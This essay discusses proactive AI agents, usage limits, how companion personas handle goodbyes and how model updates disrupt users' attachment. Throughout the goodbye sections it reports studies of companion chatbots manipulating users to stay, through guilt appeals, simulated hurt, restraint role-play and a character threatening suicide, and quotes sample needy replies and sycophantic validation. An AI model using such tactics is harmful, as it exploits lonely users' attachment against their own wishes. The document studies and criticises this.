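General assistants have recently begun to start interactions themselves. An early example was Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that used past chats to do research overnight and presented summaries in the morning. The summaries lasted one day unless the user saved them or started a conversation about them, which gave people a reason to look daily. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* announces that the company is replacing the feature with scheduled tasks, such as a daily briefing that the user requests. The company says it found unprompted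 help most useful when it was personalised, practical and "steerable by the user".

The personal agents of late 2026 also offer help without being asked. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse, launched on 8 September, as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". It remembers what matters to a person, who can tell it to forget particular things. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* adds that Muse can use earlier conversations to make unprompted suggestions, and that users can name it, give it an avatar and adjust how proactive it is.

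OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which it calls "always-on agents" (*Introducing dots*). Each has its own cloud computer and browser, and keeps working after the user closes the chat. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes them as colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name and can also reach through Slack or Microsoft Teams. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide, promising that dots "find ways to help before you ask" (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Its examples are all practical, such as catching an unexpected increase in an internet bill, or noticing that a television the user recently bought has become cheaper and starting a refund request once the user approves.

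These agents differ from a companion app that messages someone to say it misses them. An agent that handles the internet bill might even reduce the time people spend in conversation, because they don't have to stay with it while it works. But a named character that remembers the user, is always on and starts conversations has most of the features of a companion, and Vera's relationship with Theodore began with a practical task, counting calories in dog food. It is unclear whether agents like these will lead to many such relationships.

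A sensible default would let an agent interrupt for events and for requests the user has made, but keep emotional check-ins off until the user turns them on. Muse has a useful control for how proactive it is, but the default setting will matter more, because more than half of the people in Rainie and Husser's survey had customised nothing about the chatbot they used.

### Reminders, caps and pauses

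The mildest limit on availability is a reminder to take a break. ChatGPT began showing these reminders during long sessions on 4 August 2025. A small window reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?", and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) doesn't specify how long a session must be to trigger a reminder, and reports no results.

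China's rules for human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, whatever the user's age. California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires companion chatbots to show a reminder every three hours, but only to users the operator knows are minors. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that the Chinese rules exempt work assistants and question-answering tools without sustained emotional interaction, and largely leave providers to judge what counts as sustained. It is therefore unclear whether the rules cover an assistant that someone has come to use as a confidant.

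Reminders based on continuous use will also miss the pattern that the relief loop should produce. Someone who opens an app thirty times a day for five minutes each time spends two and a half hours on it but never sees a reminder, and neither does the man who can't skip his nightly 40 minutes. China's rules also require a prominent warning when a provider detects overdependence, which addresses the problem more directly but depends on the provider being able to detect it well.

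In its announcement, OpenAI says that it does not measure success by time spent, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. Both usefulness and the relief loop would lead people to return often, so a reminder that shortened each visit while visits became more frequent would look like a success on both measures.

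Studies of phones and games offer some evidence on whether limits change behaviour, though neither is a companion. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment on smartphone use. Letting people set limits on their future screen time substantially reduced their use, and self-control problems accounted for an estimated 31% of social media use. Temporary payments for using social media less also had effects that lasted after the payments stopped. However, participants set their own limits, and the tool did more than remind them.

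Compulsory limits on games have a weaker record. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle et al., 2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common. The data did not identify players' ages, so the study could have missed a change among minors alone. Evasion is one likely reason for a weak effect, and it is a problem for chatbots too. According to Just Security, companion apps in China must include time limits in their modes for minors, but minors can get round the age checks by registering with an adult's identity or phone number.

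A daily cap might reduce use of a companion more than use of a game, because a player who runs out of time on one game can open another, while a user attached to a particular companion can't replace it so easily. That attachment also makes the cap more painful, so it should come at a time the user knows in advance, with a warning early enough to finish the conversation. Cutting a user off without notice while they are confiding something would add the harm of an outage to that of the limit.

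Closing a chatbot at night is meant to protect sleep, one of the things that harmful dependency displaces. In 2011, South Korea introduced a similar restriction, barring children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents*, judged its effect on internet use practically insignificant. Closing a chatbot at midnight also makes it unavailable when a lonely person has the fewest alternatives. A gentler design would keep it open at night but have it stop introducing new topics and offer to resume the conversation in the morning.

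Slower replies would interrupt the loop more directly than any clock does. If the chatbot took ten minutes to answer, as a friend might, Dana would have time to notice her mood changing or to put the phone down. The delay would have to be consistent and explained to users, since unpredictable delays would resemble inconsistent care on a small scale. Delays would also frustrate people with quick requests, such as for a recipe, so a general assistant should probably offer them only as a setting that people can choose for one persona or for certain hours.

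Character.AI went furthest, announcing in October 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chat by late November and limit them to two hours a day until then. The company was under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites later research that found the loss of access highly distressing for some users. Some teenagers had already been trying to quit. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* quotes one who wrote, "I try to quit, but I feel empty". Losing access might help someone in that position stop when willpower had not been enough, but it might still be painful.

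Do and colleagues also studied 19 disruptions to AI companions, using about seven million Reddit posts and comments. They compared the 90 days before each change with the 14 days after it, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately when a disruption began. But this result averages every kind of disruption, including complete shutdowns, so it doesn't estimate the effect of a two-hour cap. Unless users lost access altogether, the researchers included a change only if there was a record of users reacting badly to it, which would exclude any limit that people accepted quietly. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether the teenagers who lost Character.AI were sleeping better by the spring or had moved to another app.

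### The case against limits

Critics of usage limits can fairly ask why a company or government should decide that an adult has had enough comfort for one evening, when nobody rations novels or phone calls between friends. Limits would also mostly burden people with the least company, who may have no one else to spend the freed time with. Some of them may be at risk of suicide, like the students who credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts. Closing the app on one such person during a crisis could lead to a death, while the benefits to everyone else are modest and uncertain.

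The best reply appeals to what users themselves want. Knox and colleagues distinguish a person's immediate desires from the desires they hold about those desires. Their example is giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. On this view, a chatbot that keeps talking at 2 a.m. to a user who asked it not to fails to respect her autonomy, because it serves one of her wishes at the expense of another. The phone experiment suggests that many people will set such limits on themselves if given the means.

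This reply supports limits that adults choose, and perhaps default limits that they can switch off with one tap, but not a compulsory cap on someone who has thought about her evenings with a companion and is happy with them. A company that guesses at her deeper wishes instead of asking her could use the same argument to justify almost anything. Compulsory limits are easier to justify for children, because adults already set their bedtimes, but how access ends can still harm them.

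Every limit should have an exception for users who may be at risk, letting them keep talking and also directing them to a person who can help. China's rules already require providers to intervene when they detect a crisis such as suicidal intent, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Detection will sometimes fail because people in despair don't always say so, which is a good reason to prefer limits that adults can override. But keeping the chat open doesn't guarantee safety. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm.

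Overriding a time limit will sometimes become a nightly routine. If a user taps past a midnight limit she set herself eleven nights in a row, that is fairly good evidence that she has lost control of her use, and far better evidence than her total hours. The product could raise it with her the next afternoon, when she is neither upset nor tired, and ask whether she wants a stricter limit, a later one or none.

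## How the persona shows warmth, expresses needs and handles goodbyes

When a user says goodbye for the night, the chatbot's reply can make it easier or harder for her to leave. That reply depends largely on the persona. One companion may wish her a good night while another begs her to stay, even if both run on the same model and remember the same things about her.

### Warmth, feelings and need

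People who call a chatbot warm may mean one of three things. The chatbot may be kind and attentive to the user, which it can do by being patient, taking her troubles seriously and encouraging her plans, without saying anything about itself. It may claim to have feelings or a life, for example by saying that it loved a film or grew up by the sea. Or it may claim to need the user, which makes her responsible for how it feels.

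In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman felt lonely while travelling and sent her companion a photo of the place. The companion recommended a Hunan restaurant nearby and, when she asked how it knew, said it had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. It told this story without asking anything of her. She knew the story was invented, but she stopped feeling lonely.

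Another participant told his companion, a ChatGPT persona, that he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. It answered that his tiredness had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once "life starts getting better". He stopped talking about his tiredness and asked what was worrying it.

A chatbot that says it has no feelings can't plausibly claim to need the user, for instance by saying it will be lonely. But a chatbot can claim feelings without claiming need, and it can be warm without claiming either. Studies rarely separate these features. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the steering vector increased friendliness and claims of emotion together, so the trial can't show which made people sadder to lose the chatbot.

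### The urge to look after something

De Freitas argues that a companion's claims of need engage the user's caregiving system rather than the attachment system. The caregiving system leads people to offer protection when someone else seems distressed. A companion that only comforts its user engages the attachment system, so she loses some comfort when she leaves. If it also seems hurt or frightened when she leaves, she has to give up the comfort and abandon someone who appears to need her, which De Freitas calls caregiving-system capture.

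Very simple machines can make people want to care for them. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, recalls the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a baby alien on its screen that died if its owner didn't feed it. Owners looked after it even though they knew it wasn't alive. The sociologist Sherry Turkle said that such objects "push on our evolutionary buttons". If she is right, reminding users that a companion is software will do little to relieve their guilt about leaving it.

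Knox and colleagues cite research on Replika forums in which people described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a woman who said good morning to her companion and told him she loved him. He asked repeatedly whether she meant it, and she kept swearing that she did. She came to think he might need company more than she did, because he could feel alive only while they were talking.

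The usual explanation for why companion chatbots displace people is that they satisfy the wish for company or spare users the unpredictability of other people. De Freitas suggests that users may also give the chatbot some of the care they would have given to a friend. He expects this risk to be greater for older people who have lost the relatives or pets they looked after, and for teenagers, whose social sensitivity develops faster than their impulse control.

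Researchers could test the idea by checking two of his predictions, neither of which has been confirmed yet. Needy messages should keep people talking longer the more attached those people are. Feelings of responsibility for the AI should also help explain any loss of human contact, even after accounting for how much comfort people seek from it.

Being needed may be good for people. Li suggested that students who texted the chatbot Sam may have missed the chance to care for someone, and many lonely people do well with a dog. But a dog's need for a walk ends once it has had one, and a virtual plant that a user waters once a day makes a similarly limited demand. If a companion shows distress whenever a user tries to leave, she can meet its demand only by staying.

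### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and his colleagues audited how five popular companion apps and Flourish, a mental wellness app, reply to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye chosen at random from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They started each conversation afresh so that earlier ones could not influence it. The "1,200 real farewells" mentioned in the paper's abstract are real app replies to these scripted goodbyes.

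Two people independently sorted the 200 replies from each app. Across the five companion apps, 37.4% of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. (Some press reports give 43%, which doesn't match the paper's October 2025 version.) The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. None of Flourish's replies contained such a tactic, so a chatbot can offer emotional support without manipulating users.

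The companion's most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. At other times it implied that it would be hurt if the user left, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. In a few replies, it ignored the goodbye. These tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship.

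The rates indicate what a new user is likely to encounter, but they don't show that a company planned it. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so a possessive reply may come from a character whose creator wanted a possessive lover. The paper doesn't establish whether the tactics come from training, developers' instructions or neither. Many users would also never see these replies because they leave without saying goodbye. In a preliminary study of three apps, just under a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving.

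### How long people stayed, and why

To test whether the tactics work, the same researchers had 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes to "Jessie", a chatbot they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to send a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

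| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit that used this tactic | Average time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Something to miss: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
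| Pressure to answer: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Hurt by leaving: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost nothing more. The most effective reply held people for about 80 extra seconds. That is a short time on one evening, which is all the experiment covered, but a companion can use the same tactic every evening.

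The researchers also asked people how they felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed for "one more thing". Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, probably because angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Enjoyment explained none of the effects.

A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the "one more thing" hook with a neutral reply. The hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale, but people didn't expect to enjoy continuing the conversation any more than they did after the neutral reply. This looks like a very small-scale case of wanting without liking. The hook worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

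Some people also stayed in the chat out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. One participant whose chatbot had role-played grabbing them by the arm offered to come back, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

These results fit poorly with the idea of caregiving capture. The reply that appealed most directly to care, "I exist solely for you", kept people in the conversation for the shortest time of the five, and guilt didn't explain any of the effects. De Freitas nevertheless cites the audit and these experiments as direct evidence for the idea. The paper attributes the lack of a guilt effect to people seldom feeling guilty about leaving someone they met fifteen minutes ago. That is reasonable, but it means the experiments tested needy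 messages on the people least likely to respond to them. The comparison of five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations doesn't help much, because neither is long enough to form a bond and that experiment used only the curiosity hook.

The interviews by Chen and Hiniker come closer to the situation the theory describes. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app after her exams said the companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". When a 21-year-old tried to leave a possessive character on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship. The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached people who had posted about their experiences, so these cases show that a companion's expressions of need can distress attached users, but not how often they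 do.

### What a company gains from a needy persona

A company can gain from a persona that makes leaving difficult. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox". Companion apps promise to relieve loneliness, but a user who becomes less lonely may need the app less, while one who grows more dependent brings in more data and revenue. Developers can therefore profit from prolonging users' loneliness. Muldoon and Parke accept that a service people value can benefit both users and companies up to a point. They argue about incentives and don't measure how often companies act on them.

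A company that earns money from advertising gains revenue from every extra hour people spend on its app. Under a flat subscription, an extra hour brings in nothing and adds to the company's computing bill, so someone who talks twice a week and renews every year is an excellent customer. Subscriptions therefore give the company less reason to prolong a conversation and more reason to prevent a cancellation.

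In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) also found some of the same appeals at cancellation. They told characters in Replika, Nomi, Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and added that it would miss the user deeply. Replika's asked what was making the user want to cancel "our chats". These were single replies to new accounts, so they don't show how often the apps respond this way.

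All five companion apps that Rauh's team examined sold a virtual currency on top of a flat fee, and users could spend it on gifts for the character, among other things. In Replika, the companion's avatar appeared behind the subscription offer and reacted happily when the user bought something for it. A persona that seems to want things gives users a reason to spend more than the flat fee.

Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use through subscriptions and could earn five times as much with advertising like that of social media. At those rates, someone who talks for two hours a day would bring in about $9 a month instead of $1.80, and the company would have a direct reason to want them to talk longer.

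Customers may turn against apps that use the crudest tactics. In the experiment on quitting, replies that tried to restrain people or implied hurt raised their intention to leave the app by 24 points or more, and made them more likely to complain about it to others. The "one more thing" reply kept people longest but did the company no measurable harm. Market pressure could therefore eliminate the cruder tactics and leave the most effective one in use.

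In De Freitas's own data, people who read the hook rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but this didn't make them want to quit. This seems slightly at odds with his comment to Karpas that people are not very good at noticing manipulation in this form. In a webinar abstract also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceive an intention to manipulate. Teaching users to recognise the hook might therefore protect some of them, though it would leave the work to them.

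### One goodbye, three personas

Suppose Dana, whose partner Sam has moved out, writes at 11:40 p.m.: "I should sleep. Thanks for listening tonight. I'm having lunch with Amira tomorrow and I'm a bit nervous about it."

| Persona | Reply |
|---|---|
| Cold | "Acknowledged. You can start a new conversation at any time." |
| Warm without need | "Good night, Dana. It makes sense to be nervous after a few weeks apart, and Amira did ring you twice. Sleep well, and enjoy lunch." |
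| Needy | "Already? I was just about to tell you something. It gets so quiet here when you go. You'll come and find me straight after Amira, won't you?" |

The cold reply lets Dana leave, but it ignores what she just confided. She might feel foolish for thanking it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, more people felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest chatbot than after saying goodbye to any of the others.

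In the warm reply, the chatbot responds to her nerves and reminds her of something that may make lunch easier. It doesn't ask a question, so she doesn't have to answer, and it says nothing about its own state. She can talk about the lunch afterwards if she wants, but she hasn't promised to.

The needy reply uses four of the audited tactics in four sentences. "Already?" suggests that Dana is leaving too soon, and the untold story gives her something to miss if she goes. Mentioning the quiet room implies that she is responsible for the companion's loneliness. The last question presses her for an answer and treats lunch with a friend as a break between chats. Dana may well like the reply because it sounds affectionate, so asking users whether they enjoyed a reply is a poor way to detect the problem.

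A persona with an invented life could say good night and add that it was going to finish its novel. Some designers will object to this because it's untrue, but it wouldn't keep Dana from leaving. It might even reassure her that the companion has something to do without her. The invention is a bigger problem if she comes to believe it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would, right away, and she concluded that he "probably really did love me".

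"Never ask a question after a goodbye" would be a good default, but it would be dangerous to follow it without exception. If Dana had written that she was tired of everything and wanted to thank the chatbot for the last time, the chatbot should have asked whether she was safe. That question would serve her interests, and a good outcome might be that she stops talking to the chatbot and rings someone.

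### Written rules on reliance

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs the company's models to support people's connections with others, even when a user sees the assistant as a companion, and to avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the models should aim to benefit users, not to raise revenue or to increase time on the site that does users no good. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August clarified what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate with teenagers.

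In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic judges reliance partly by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping them find other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend improves their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

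Both sets of rules allow the warm reply to Dana and clearly count against the needy one. Anthropic's test is harder to apply to less obvious cases, because the model has to predict what Dana would endorse from only the conversation and its stored memory. Her midnight limit helps because it rules out starting a new story at 11:55 p.m.

Personas that users write themselves are harder to handle. Someone may ask for a jealous lover because jealousy makes a better story, just as readers enjoy novels about people they wouldn't want to live with. It seems reasonable to let the character express need within the fiction but stop when the user really wants to leave. The character can plead with a departing sailor in a scene, but when the user writes that she has work in the morning, the reply should let her go. The model will sometimes misjudge whether a goodbye is part of the story, and interrupting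 a scene by mistake is a smaller error than pressing a user to stay.

Published rules also don't guarantee behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude’s new constitution* that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the document's ideals. De Freitas's audit didn't include ChatGPT or Claude, but a general assistant can produce a needy persona, as it did for the student whose ChatGPT companion expressed fear of losing him. Repeating the audit on general assistants, with personas that users have developed over months, would show how well the assistants follow the rules. The rules don't cover companion apps that run on other companies' models.

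Karpas reports that lawmakers in nearly every US state have introduced chatbot safety bills in the past two years, and that most focus on transparency or disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told her that almost all users already know this, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. Tamagotchi owners also responded emotionally to something they knew was a machine.

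Oregon and Washington have gone further, with laws that address manipulative tactics towards minors and take effect in January 2027. Manipulation is a better target than disclosure because it concerns what the chatbot does to the user. The laws' effect will depend largely on which replies count as manipulative. A plea such as "I exist solely for you" is easy to recognise, but "one more thing" looks innocent unless someone notices that it follows every goodbye. The focus on minors also leaves out many people in the research. All of De Freitas's experiments involved adults, and the woman whose companion threatened suicide was 21.

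### Keeping the warmth

Some people will object that any attempt to make companions less engaging takes kindness away from people who get little of it, and there is evidence for this objection. In De Freitas's experiments on loneliness, people felt better largely because they felt heard, and a chatbot that responds to grief with a flat acknowledgment will not make anyone feel heard.

But a persona can be warm without expressing needs. De Freitas recommends that designers keep empathy, validation and consistent availability, and remove guilt appeals, simulated distress at parting and language about restraining the user. His experiments offer some support for this. The neutral goodbye in the first experiment was friendly: "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day." In the follow-up, people who received a neutral goodbye expected as much enjoyment from the chatbot as those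 who received the hook, so a kind goodbye that lets users leave doesn't seem to make the chatbot less appealing, at least to new users.

Validation needs more care than his list suggests. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do", and she began to trust it more and ask for its judgement more often. A warm friend could have sympathised and still doubted that giving up was smart. Warmth and sycophancy rose together in the model that Kirk and colleagues steered, so designers who want warmth without sycophancy will have to train and test for each separately.

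A chatbot that is warm but never says it needs the user may still make people attached, since attachment in the month-long trial peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking. But the trial found no average effect on emotional health, which weakens both the claim that people need a warm chatbot and the claim that a warm chatbot harms them. Designers have a stronger case for removing expressions of need than for removing warmth, because expressions of need make it harder for the user to leave and offer her little that warmth doesn't.

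The objection is strongest for people who already have a needy companion. When the Replika user who had deleted the app logged in again years later, her companion said it had missed her. Some people wait all day to hear that. Removing such lines overnight would change a character that users love, and they might feel the loss before any relief. New personas can start without claims of need. For existing ones, it would be kinder to explain the change beforehand, start by removing the pleas that follow a goodbye, and leave the greetings alone for a while.

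## What happens when an update changes the persona

If an overnight update removed a needy AI companion's pleas, the companion would keep all its stored memories, including the user's job, her mother's name and the joke they started in March. Yet she might feel that she was talking to someone else. Researchers use the term "identity discontinuity" for a user's perception that a companion is no longer the same individual after a change.

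### The same memories in a different voice

Updating a companion's model can change how it talks, even if its stored memory of the user stays the same. Suppose Dana's assistant has stored a note that she is nervous about lunch with Amira and an instruction to tease her gently. The old model writes, "You've rehearsed this lunch more than most people rehearse a wedding. Just go." After an update, the new model writes, "A bit nervous, are we? Here are three tips for reconnecting with a friend." Both replies use the memory correctly, so both would pass a memory test. But Dana had grown fond of the old model's voice, and the stored note and instruction don't preserve it, because two models can follow "tease her gently" in different ways.

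*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people found changes in morality or personality more disruptive to identity than changes in memories or desires. If users judge chatbots the same way, a provider that transfers the memories but changes the personality has kept the part that matters less to whether users see the chatbot as the same one.

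A company also can't recreate a lost personality by repeating the training. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that, according to an OpenAI developer, random factors change a model's personality with every training run. The company can, however, keep the old weights and continue running them.

### Replika's overnight change

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop using Italian users' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people (Pollina and Coulter, 2023, *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*). The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. According to De Freitas and colleagues, Replika responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic role play for users everywhere,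 without alerting them.

The app delivered the new policy in the companion's voice. The Standard's *When your AI chatbot stops loving you back* reports that when users suggested anything sexual, chatbots replied, "Let's do something we're both comfortable with". The reply sounded like a partner's decision, whereas a notice from the company would have told users that the rules had changed. One user, Travis Butterworth, and his chatbot, Lily Rose, were even designated as married in the app. Only subscribers had access to sexual role play, but free users also complained that their companions' personalities had changed, so the update may have altered more than the company intended.

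Moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika's parent company, Luka, let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and Boles reports that the Italian ban on the app is still in force.

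### The two removals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. This was a poor joke to make in front of people who considered the model a friend. According to press coverage cited in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), one student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The remark describes identity discontinuity well, since the model had changed while the app and the chat history stayed the same.

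Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, but in September it began testing a system that could send individual messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch models mid-chat when the conversation became sensitive or emotional (quoted in Willison, 2025). Someone could talk to GPT-4o about dinner, mention her divorce and get an answer from another model. If she used the companion as a safe haven, it would be replaced just when she needed it and return once the subject was lighter. Attachment theory predicts that this kind of inconsistency makes people cling more.

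In a livestream in late October, Altman promised that paying adults would keep access to GPT-4o, at least for the time being. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, notes that 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Those users had to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a submenu for every new chat, so the low figure partly reflects how hard GPT-4o was to reach.

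Users who switched to a newer model didn't necessarily find stability. OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after retiring GPT-4o.

### Why OpenAI wanted people to stop using GPT-4o

OpenAI's announcement that it was retiring GPT-4o emphasised low use and better replacements. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that the company also retired the model because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, suicide attempts and mental breakdowns among ChatGPT users, and at least one killing by a user. The Human Line Project, a victim-support group, said that GPT-4o was involved in most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had compiled. These are allegations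 and self-selected reports, and because GPT-4o was the default model for over a year, it would feature in many of them even if it were no worse than others.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compared GPT-4o with an updated GPT-5 by having clinicians rate their responses in difficult conversations. GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesired responses when users showed signs of emotional reliance, 52% fewer in conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 39% fewer in those about psychosis, mania and similar problems. OpenAI chose hard cases, so these figures don't show how often either model failed in ordinary use. The company also decided what counted as a desired response, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

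The version of GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August was an earlier one than the version that did so well. On an automated test of emotional reliance, the October version followed OpenAI's guidelines 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the mid-August version. The safety evidence therefore supports the retirement in February much better than the sudden switch in August.

### What the mourning research found

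De Freitas and colleagues studied both updates in *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They classified the tone and emotion of 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT and recorded any explicit mention of loss or mental health. Boles reports the main results for the 30 days before and after each update.

| Measure | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
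|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also increased on both sets of forums. Users described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else". The shift was larger at Replika, which makes sense because the app is built around intimate relationships, while many people on a ChatGPT forum have no companion to lose. But Replika's users also had no warning, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 beforehand, so the type of product may not explain the whole difference.

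The mental health figures are percentages of the posts that already expressed a loss, so they do not mean that a fifth of Replika users had a crisis. In the 2024 preprint, which used a smaller set of 12,793 Replika posts, mentions of mental health rose from 0.13% of all posts to 0.65%. This was a fivefold increase, but to a total of only 63 posts. The published study searched for terms such as "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope", which can't establish a diagnosis.

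Reddit data have other limits. People who post about a chatbot tend to be its heaviest users, and an update changes who posts. In the preprint, Replika posts rose from 93 a day to 374, so many of the people who complained afterwards may not have posted before. The rise in negative posts therefore doesn't measure how much any one person's mood changed. Automated classification also introduces errors. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled sad, they found explicit sadness in 65, and only 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion. The daily averages in the preprint also imply that about 25% of posts were negative before the update, almost twice the published figure.

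In the preprint's data, negativity didn't rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor routine grumbling about updates explains the reaction. Smith and colleagues describe a survey from shortly after the role-play update in which users who perceived more change in their companion's identity reported more mourning and worse wellbeing. However, people who were already distressed may have noticed more change.

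De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn losing their companion. The average answer was 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Replika's chief executive helped the researchers recruit through the company's official forums, so these respondents were probably more devoted than most users.

Controlled experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers asked users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn the original companion. They randomly assigned 320 people to versions of one scenario and 302 to versions of another.

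| Experiment | Imagined update | Expected mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| First | No change | 8 |
| First | No change, with an option to go back | 16 |
| First | Companion becomes cold | 51 |
| First | Companion becomes cold, with an option to go back | 39 |
| Second | No change | 14 |
| Second | Companion understands language and emotions better | 21 |
| Second | Companion can talk to thousands of users and love hundreds of them at once | 40 |

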